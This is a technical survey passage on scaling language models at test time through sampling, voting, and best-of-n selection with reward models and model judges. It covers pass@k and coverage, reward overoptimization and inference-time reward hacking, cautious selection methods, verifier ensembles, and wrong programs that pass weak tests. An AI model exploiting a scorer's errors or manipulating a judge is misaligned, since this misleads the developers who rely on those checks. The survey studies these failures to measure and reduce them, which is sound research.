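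*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its answer is correct and a model judge also accepts the reasoning. Manual inspection of many cases showed that Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without reinforcement learning, frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The judge is a small model that makes mistakes, so the paper reports results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of several judgments to be favorable.

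However, flawed reasoning doesn't always mean that a correct answer was luck. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 responses with a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning. In eight, the model was only exploring an idea or later corrected the error. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two responses lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, about how a mute changes the vibration of a violin, the model got the direction of a change right for the wrong reason.

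Multiple-choice tests are much more exposed to guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then

a = K + (1 - K) × c

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* uses this assumption to derive a limit on how well any signal from the model could separate right answers from wrong ones, since a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers are guesses. Llama 3.3 70B scored 42.9% on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, which implies that it knew about 24% of the answers and that about 44% of its correct responses were guesses. Guessing evenly among the four options would have brought its coverage to almost 100% after 100 tries, but the actual figure was 81%, so on some questions the model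 kept choosing the same few wrong letters. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its coverage curves because guessing inflates them.

Another approach is to require more than one success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights proportional to (1 - τ)^(k-1), so at large k it mostly reflects problems that the model rarely solves. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%. Cover@τ measures how reliable a model is, but it can't separate luck from skill, because a rare correct answer may come with sound reasoning, as the check of GSM8K responses showed.

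### When agreement misleads

Wang and colleagues found that agreement was a good sign of a correct answer on grade-school problems, but it can be a very poor one on graduate-level science questions. As the previous section described, voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on most of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna hypothesized this effect from 47 of the questions and published the hypothesis, with a threshold of one third, before analyzing the other 151. On those, voting over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on 60.3% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.6% for Llama-3-8B. The Qwen model's gain in average accuracy from voting also disappeared on these 151 questions, with one sample and a vote of 64 both scoring 31.8%.

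On individual questions, voting lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by as much as 47 points and raised it by as much as 66. If a developer could pick the best number of votes for each question, from one to 64, the model's accuracy across all 198 questions would reach about 49%, compared with 37% using 64 votes on every question. The 49% figure is a few points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to pick the number of votes and to measure the result.

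One way to get some of this gain without an answer key is to use agreement among the samples. Bahuguna drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters of them gave it, and otherwise took a vote of 64 samples. This used about a third fewer samples but did not change accuracy, which stayed at 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. The Llama figure is barely above chance and lower than in its low-agreement group. Bahuguna has no explanation for this, and the high-agreement group is small.

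Bahuguna also measured how strongly the Qwen model preferred the letter it chose over the other letters. More confident responses were somewhat more likely to be correct across different questions, but confidence was not detectably related to correctness among responses to the same question, which are the ones a selector has to choose between. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that weighting the votes by probability did not help.

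Neither of Bahuguna's models was trained to reason at length, and such training may not solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and in all four comparisons, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better with reasoning off. Lucky guesses can't explain this. Models are more accurate with reasoning on, so fewer of their correct answers should be guesses, which should make agreement more informative.

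### Voting on every step of a task

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser, choosing one action at a time, such as clicking a link or filling in a form. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, sampled several candidate actions at every step and carried out the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks that a program can check, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten and was 43.0% with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, success fell with every increase, from 22.6% with one candidate to 20.2% with five, 17.9% with ten and 15.1% with twenty, and using twenty candidates took about 21 times as many tokens as using one.

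Lee and colleagues think the votes were probably split among different wordings of the same action, which can let a worse action win. They already had a model merge equivalent actions before the count, so this explanation holds only if the merging failed fairly often. Task length also matters, since Online-Mind2Web tasks take about 17 steps. If every step had to go right, a drop in per-step accuracy from 91.6% to 89.5% would be enough to lower the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%.

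The decline on Online-Mind2Web is less certain than the WebArena-Lite results, which are averages over three runs. Lee and colleagues ran each setting once, and a model judged whether the agent had succeeded. The difference between one candidate and twenty is about 22 tasks. Still, a steady decline over four settings is unlikely to be pure chance.

There is also evidence that the candidates included better actions than the ones that won the vote. Lee and colleagues replaced the vote with an arbiter, which is another call to the same model. It reads the current page and the candidates, then picks one. With five candidates per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% but made almost no difference on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter sometimes overruled a correct action that had won nearly all the votes, so their final method calls it only when the votes are divided.

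### When there is nothing to select

A better selector would have helped much less in Ma and Zhang's experiment, which used 30 questions from each of five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was among the sixteen responses only 43% of the time, so most of the errors probably came from generation. Even a perfect selector would have raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 87.7%.

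This is much smaller than the 42-point gap that Brown and colleagues' best-improving selector had at 100 samples on MATH. The number of samples explains some of the difference, since many answers missing from sixteen responses would appear in a hundred. The models also differ. Ma and Zhang's models reason at length and their vote is usually right, so a selector has fewer mistakes to correct.

Because so many correct answers were missing, Ma and Zhang also tested methods that can produce new ones. Each method makes eight further attempts, and if at least k of the eight agree on a different answer, that answer overrides the vote. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, and a regression if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing, so

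change in accuracy = (rescues - regressions) / number of cases

Average accuracy alone can hide regressions, which are correct answers that the voting rule made wrong. When the eight attempts were programs the model wrote to compute the answer, requiring five to agree gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six gave 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The net gains are close, at 2.15 and 2.59 points.

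Asking the same model to reason through the question eight more times did very little. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses gave the same wrong answer 31% of the time, and no answer got five votes 60% of the time. The programs did better partly because Ma and Zhang ran them. In a separate test, they asked one model to predict what its programs would print instead of running them, and this produced no overrides. Running the same programs produced 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, although the overrides came from only five questions.

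The largest gains came from adding a second, more accurate model. DeepSeek's R1-8B scored 69.6% with a vote over its own sixteen responses. Accuracy rose 14 points, to 83.6%, when Qwen3-30B could override that vote if five of its eight responses agreed. But a plain vote over the same eight Qwen responses scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's responses added nothing. Ma and Zhang recommend trying a more accurate model on its own before building a correction system around a weaker one.

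### Coverage that levels off

Drawing more samples may not produce the missing answers either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Lucky guesses are very unlikely because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

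| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (%) | 29 | 35 | 39 | 43 | 45 | 46 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that coverage would stop rising somewhere below 50%. To check this, it picked ten unsolved problems at random and tried each another 100 times, with no successes. The model might still be able to solve some of them at a success rate too low to show up reliably in 100 attempts. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would need about 700 attempts to have an even chance of solving it.

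Pooling the GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other systems raised coverage somewhat, to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that coverage would level off below 70% even if all the systems were run endlessly. The systems mostly solved the same problems. In its 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved fourteen such problems.

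New models exceeded this estimate within a year. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Tier 4 is harder than the three tiers Epoch AI used, so the model would almost certainly score well above 70% on those too. The plateau was a limit on what 2025 models could reach through repeated sampling, and better training removed it.

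Errors in the answer key may also have caused part of the plateau. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit however often it tries, and in a coverage curve that problem looks the same as one the model can't solve. In 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released that June corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, 43% in total. Models may have solved some of the flawed problems anyway, so it is hard to say how much the errors lowered the curve.

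### Measuring without an answer key

Measuring coverage and the selection rate requires an answer key, and errors in the key can distort either one. In GSM8K, a faulty key made wrong answers count as correct, and in FrontierMath, faulty keys may have made solvable problems look impossible. Without a key, researchers can measure how much the responses agree, but Bahuguna's results show that agreement may indicate little about whether they are correct.

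Formal proof can avoid this problem in some of mathematics. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. Nobody needs to know the answers in advance, because Lean can check any proof. If the Lean statements express the problems correctly, selection also loses almost no correct proofs, and a failure means that the system didn't produce one.

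Legal memos and research plans have no answer key or proof checker, so someone has to read and judge the drafts to find out whether the selector missed a good one among a hundred. Any mistakes that reader makes affect the measurement of both factors.

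## Experiments that let a learned score choose the answer

If nobody has time to read a hundred drafts of a legal memo, a developer can train a reward model on people's judgments of earlier drafts. Best-of-n then returns the new draft that the model scores highest. Unlike a vote, this works when no two drafts are alike, and it can return a good answer that appears only once. But a draft may rank first because of an error in its score.

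### How a reward model learns to score answers

Training usually starts from an existing language model. The developer adds a small output layer that produces a single number for each prompt and answer. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. If the preferred answer scores s1 and the other scores s0, a standard loss function (the quantity that training reduces), which Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe, is

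loss = log(1 + e^(s0 - s1))

This formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the person prefers the higher-scored answer and 2.13 if not, so the loss is largest when the rejected answer has a much higher score. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

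For problems with known answers, a developer can label solutions as right or wrong instead of asking people which they prefer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems they created for the purpose. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions, then used it to generate 100 solutions to each problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. For each test problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score.

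The first model went through the training problems only twice. Further passes kept improving its accuracy when it gave a single answer, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 samples soon fell because its solutions became too alike.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. Adding the verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. With a small training set, the verifier didn't help, probably because it learned the answers to particular problems before it learned general signs of correct reasoning.

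Accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the model writing the solutions could still work well. They suspect that such verifiers rely on rough cues, which some wrong solutions will also show.

A vote among the highest-scored solutions did better than taking the top one. The vote worked best when it included the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200. One wrong solution with an unusually high score can't win such a vote alone.

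### Why the highest score attracts errors

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-n is subject to what economists call the winner's curse. The highest score tends to be an overestimate, just as the highest bid at an auction usually comes from someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

Overestimates alone don't make it harmful to draw more samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a score that equals an answer's true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

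variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer's quality is on average half as far above the mean as its score. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 answers averages 3.5 above the mean in score and 1.8 above it in quality. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. As the number of answers grows, the top score overstates quality by more, but quality still rises.

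Quality can fall if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and get a high score, 69% are wrong and get a low score, and 1% are wrong in a way that earns the highest score of all. Best-of-n succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and none of the 1%, so

accuracy = 0.99^n - 0.69^n

where 0.99^n is the chance of avoiding the 1% and 0.69^n is the chance that every answer is wrong and low-scoring.

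| Samples | Coverage (%) | Accuracy of best-of-n (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 76 | 73 |
| 10 | 97 | 88 |
| 30 | 100 | 74 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Accuracy peaks at ten samples. With 1,000 samples, one of the high-scoring wrong answers is almost certain to be present, and the system returns it. Yet this scorer would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 98.6% of the time, so it would look excellent in a test on such pairs.

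For the general case, rank all the answers the model might give by score, and let u be an answer's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let c(u) be the share of answers at that position that are correct. The position of the highest-scored of n answers has probability density n × u^(n-1), which gives

accuracy = ∫ c(u) × n × u^(n-1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

As n grows, almost all the weight moves to the top of the ranking. Half the time, the winner comes from the top 4.2% of answers when n is 16, the top 0.7% when n is 100, and the top 0.07% when n is 1,000. If c(u) approaches a limit at the top of the ranking, accuracy approaches the same limit, which is the precision among the highest-scored answers. That limit is zero in the example, but if three quarters of the top 1% were correct, accuracy would approach 75%. The plateau that Brown and colleagues saw could therefore have the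 same cause as the decline in the table.

Reward models are likely to make more errors on the answers they score highest, because developers train them mostly on typical answers, with few extreme examples. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length without limit, and a large enough search will find answers that are far too long.

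### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring this effect takes many quality judgments, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then picked answers by proxy reward and scored them with the gold model.

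On average, the proxy reward kept rising with n, while the true reward rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection had shifted the returned answers away from the model's ordinary ones. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely selection has made the answer it returns. An answer at position u becomes n × u^(n-1) times as likely, and the average of log u among the winners is -1/n. If no answers tie, the divergence is therefore

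KL = log n + (n - 1) × (-1/n) = log n - (n - 1)/n

with natural logarithms. They defined the distance d as the square root of this quantity and found that the true reward closely followed

true reward = d(α - βd)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the level of a single answer at d = α/β. The table gives the distances for several values of n, with the reward for α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are made up for illustration. Reward is measured in standard deviations, with zero as the average for a single answer.

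| Samples | KL | Distance d | True reward if α = 1 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted. This is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had chosen it after seeing all the results.

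Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. This is mild evidence against the worry that a more capable model will exploit a fixed scorer faster, but it rests on only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

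They attribute α partly to random noise, which reduces the gain from selection, and β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Random noise alone can't explain the results, because it would never make the true reward fall.

The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results for individual questions are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model scored a sponge highest among ten answers, a description of a tornado highest among both 100 and 1,000, and a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado -0.34 and the pothole 0.55.

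Most people would disagree with the gold model about that riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The two models may also share errors, since both are reward models from the same family. Both problems could make selection look safer in this experiment than it would be with human judges.

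### Whether a more cautious rule does better

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can degrade even when the reward model is accurate on average. Let ε be the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers, and let C measure how rare good answers are. If a problem has one correct answer, C is 1/p. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy by at most about

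C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

once n is large enough, ignoring constant factors. The first part shrinks with n because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because more samples also find more of the reward model's mistakes.

In the example above, the second part comes from the high-scoring wrong answers. If the scorer gives them 1 when they deserve 0 and is almost exact elsewhere, its mean squared error is about 0.01, so ε is 0.1. At 100 samples, ε√n is already 1, and the bound no longer rules out complete failure. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall does grow this way, so the problem isn't just a loose bound. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can fall short by around ε^(2/3), while the best possible method falls short by about ε. If ε is 0.001, those shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

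Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always take the top answer. It picks an answer at random after multiplying each answer's original probability by a weight:

weight = (score - cutoff)/caution, or zero if the score is below the cutoff

The developer chooses how cautious the algorithm is, and it then computes the cutoff that makes the average weight 1. This limits how much selection can boost any one answer, so a very rare answer stays fairly rare even if its score is extreme.

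In the example, suppose the high-scoring wrong answers score 1, the correct ones 0.9 and the other wrong ones 0.1. With a caution of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.58 and the method returns a correct answer 96% of the time, however many samples it draws beyond the number it needs, while best-of-n reaches at most 88%. But accuracy depends heavily on the level of caution. It falls to 63% with a caution of 0.5, because the method stays too close to a random pick, and to zero with a caution of 0.001, because only the high-scoring wrong answers clear the cutoff. The developer therefore has to choose a good level of caution without knowing how large the scorer's errors are.

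The experimental gains were modest. Huang and colleagues set the method to its best level of caution and compared it to best-of-n with 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On GSM8K with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Using a better reward model improved accuracy much more than changing the method did.

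Sriraman and Block (2026) partly defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, measured the wrong things. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten changes the squared error but not the choice. Sriraman and Block instead measure a reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers differently from the true reward. They judge the system by its win rate, the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh answer from the same model, with ties counting half. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the cautious method of Huang and colleagues can be much worse.

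Sriraman and Block largely agree with Huang and colleagues about problems where answers are simply right or wrong. Win rate and average reward are equivalent for these problems, and Huang and colleagues also expect a well-tuned best-of-n to be nearly optimal. They disagree about open-ended work such as essays or advice, where one answer can be much better or worse than another. Win rate ignores the size of the difference, so a system that gives slightly better advice 99 times and disastrous advice once would have a 99% win rate. Sriraman and Block make a good argument that people's comparisons rarely reveal a meaningful numerical reward, but win rate is a poor guide to whether selection is safe if rare bad answers can do serious harm.

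Sriraman and Block accept that too large an n still does harm, and they propose a variant to prevent it. The variant adds a penalty when selection makes an answer more than a set number of times as likely as it was originally. They prove that if this limit is well chosen, the win rate is optimal and doesn't decay as n grows. The variant is also simpler to run than the earlier cautious method.

Another safeguard is possible when we can tell whether two answers are the same. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, first discard answers that appear too rarely among the samples, then choose the highest-scored of the rest. They prove that drawing more samples doesn't make this method worse, although it can make both voting and plain best-of-n worse. In the example, discarding every answer that makes up less than 5% of the samples would remove the high-scoring wrong ones and keep the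 correct one. But the same filter would discard a correct answer that appeared only once in a thousand samples, so the method gives up some of the advantage that scoring has over voting.

### Stopping before the peak

A simpler remedy is to keep best-of-n but stop increasing n at the hacking threshold, which Khalaf and colleagues define as the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence continue to rise. In their analysis, the true reward may rise throughout as n grows, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem therefore allows the true reward to improve steadily, although they call it the "inevitability of reward hacking".

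According to the theorem, the true reward changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows, which would make the threshold easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that in the example the top 0.01% of answers by score are correct and the high-scoring wrong answers rank just below them. Accuracy then rises to 88% at ten samples, falls to 5.5% at 500 and passes 99% at 50,000. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once from the bottom of the score ranking to the top. A developer would need evidence from the very top of the ranking to know whether this condition is met.

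Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a collection of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to positions in the ranking and solves for the n at which a small increase would no longer change the average true reward:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n-1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at position u. For the original example, this gives n = 10. The true rewards have to come from somewhere, such as a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer. The developer needs them only once, but they are just as necessary as the answer key in earlier experiments.

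HedgeTune can also adjust a softer version of best-of-n, which picks at random but favors high scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy match the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, the tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. Because they built in this flaw, the test shows that the method can correct it but not how common it is. They also trained small proxy models on labels from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. Some of these proxies produced the rise and fall in true reward, while for others any selection made the answers worse.

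### Combining many weak scorers

Improving a score can help more than changing how a system uses it. Weaver, from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 reward models and model judges, and is based on the idea that different scorers make different mistakes. Simply averaging scores doesn't work well, because the scorers vary widely in quality and the bad ones count as much as the good ones. Across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the average score of ten highly ranked reward models selected the correct answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote.

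Weights would solve this problem, but learning them normally takes thousands of labelled answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ordinary weighted combinations on labels for 1% of the data instead of all of it, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Weaver reduces the need for labels by estimating each scorer's accuracy from how often the scorers agree.

It first turns every score into a yes or no, using a few labelled questions to set the thresholds, and drops scorers that give nearly the same verdict on everything. The labels also provide an estimate of π, the share of answers that are correct. If scorers 1 and 2 have true positive rates T1 and T2 and false positive rates F1 and F2, and their errors are independent, then

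P(both say yes) = π × T1 × T2 + (1 - π) × F1 × F2

Suppose half the answers are correct and each scorer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Each scorer then accepts half of all answers, and two scorers both accept 41%. If they each accepted half the answers at random, they would both accept only 25%. The extra agreement is evidence that the scorers are detecting something real. Three scorers give six equations, three for how often each pair accepts the same answer and three for how often each scorer accepts an answer. That is enough to estimate the six unknown rates, two per scorer, if most of the scorers are better than chance. Weaver fits the rates for all its scorers together.

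It then combines the verdicts using the odds formula for a single checker, so each yes multiplies the odds by T/F. That factor is 9 for a scorer with T = 90% and F = 10%, but only 1.2 for one with T = 60% and F = 50%.

Weaver's weak point is its assumption that scorers make independent errors. If two scorers accept the same plausible wrong answers, their agreement will lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional scorer helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

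Even so, Weaver closed nearly four fifths of the selection gap when choosing among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. Its average accuracy on the four tests was 87.7%, which was 4.2 points below the coverage of 91.9%, while a majority vote was 19.7 points below. Weaver closed only about a third of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B, using scorers of at most 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 70.0%, and coverage was 97.4%.

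Lucky guesses probably explain part of the smaller model's gap, since its coverage on GPQA Diamond was 95.2%, higher than the larger model's 81.0%. The comparison is fairer on the mathematics test MATH-500, where Weaver closed about two thirds of the gap for the larger model and just over a third for the smaller one. Good selection still depended on large scorers.

It isn't clear how few labels Weaver needs. In one comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. In another, there was no difference between 1% and 5%. The labels came from the same tests that Weaver was evaluated on, so a developer with a new kind of task would need to label some examples of it.

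The amount of computation required is a bigger obstacle. Running all the scorers on 100 answers to one question takes about 35 exaFLOPs, or 35 billion billion arithmetic operations, while a vote needs no scoring. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut scoring computation by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, so it may do worse on other kinds of questions.

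Weaver also has trouble with very hard problems, such as those from the 2024 AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explain that the model produced very few correct answers to these problems, which lowers any scorer's precision.

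## Direct tests of the checkers: test suites, model judges and proof graders

On hard problems, the benefit of selecting among answers depends on how often the checker accepts wrong ones. Researchers can measure this directly by running the checker on answers already known to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks, each with a few tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task from each of several models, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran them on the HumanEval+ tests. They did the same with MBPP, another collection of simple tasks, using 50 programs per task.

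Some wrong programs passed because the original tests were too narrow. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, a small open model, picked out the positive numbers but cut off their decimals, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. The original tests contain only whole numbers, so the program passed. Another program that passed was supposed to sort number words, such as "three one three", but dropped the repeats.

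The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the fuller tests. This pattern held across model families and came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests and found that its public tests were also uneven, accepting no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few.

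Stroebl and colleagues summarize the HumanEval results for Llama 3.1 8B by splitting the tasks into 58% that are easy for the model, where 87% of its programs are correct, and 42% that are hard, where 13% are. The original tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. If the model could keep trying until a program passed, it would return a correct program for about 72% of tasks, compared with 56% if it had a single attempt and no tests. A model that gets 75% right on its first attempt would still do better. In the experiments, GPT-4o likewise stayed ahead of several weaker models however many attempts they had.

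In the Llama example, 83% of the tasks that still have no accepted program after one attempt are hard. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises from about 16% after one attempt to 28% after unlimited attempts.

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts in this example is two. It falls to one when the penalty is twice the reward, and to zero when it is ten times the reward, because even the first attempt then loses on average.

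Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly. They shuffled the 200 programs for each task 1,000 times and scored the first program that passed. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. With smaller penalties, some models could use many more attempts, because their share of wrong programs grew more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

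The tests in this experiment never rejected a correct program, because Stroebl and colleagues removed the few tasks where that happened. Checkers in ordinary use do reject correct answers, which matters most when there are few attempts. In an example from Iyengar, a model judged an agent's patches to real software. The agent's first patch resolved the issue 32.5% of the time. Submitting the patch only if the judge approved it lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The comparison counts submitting nothing as a failure, so it doesn't measure the benefit of keeping out wrong patches.

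### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers turn to model judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen language models answer questions and judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 questions came from twelve benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model answered every question 64 times, and the judges examined eight of those answers, four correct and four wrong where possible. A judge saw the question and one answer, but not the answer key, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

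Judges accepted more correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues read some of the judges' reasoning and suggest an explanation. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is judging. On a hard problem its own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct answer because the two don't match.

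Whether judges caught mistakes depended much more on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Zhou and colleagues compared the models only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply that strong models fail on harder problems. The weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to spot. Strong models were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

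A judge's approval is very weak evidence that a solution is correct at that error rate. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a Qwen3-32B solution is correct by only 1.2, compared with 3.1 for a Llama-3.1-8B solution.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges too. Zhou and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard logical reasoning questions the judges did worse than chance. These judges are now old, and stronger ones may do better on the same problems.

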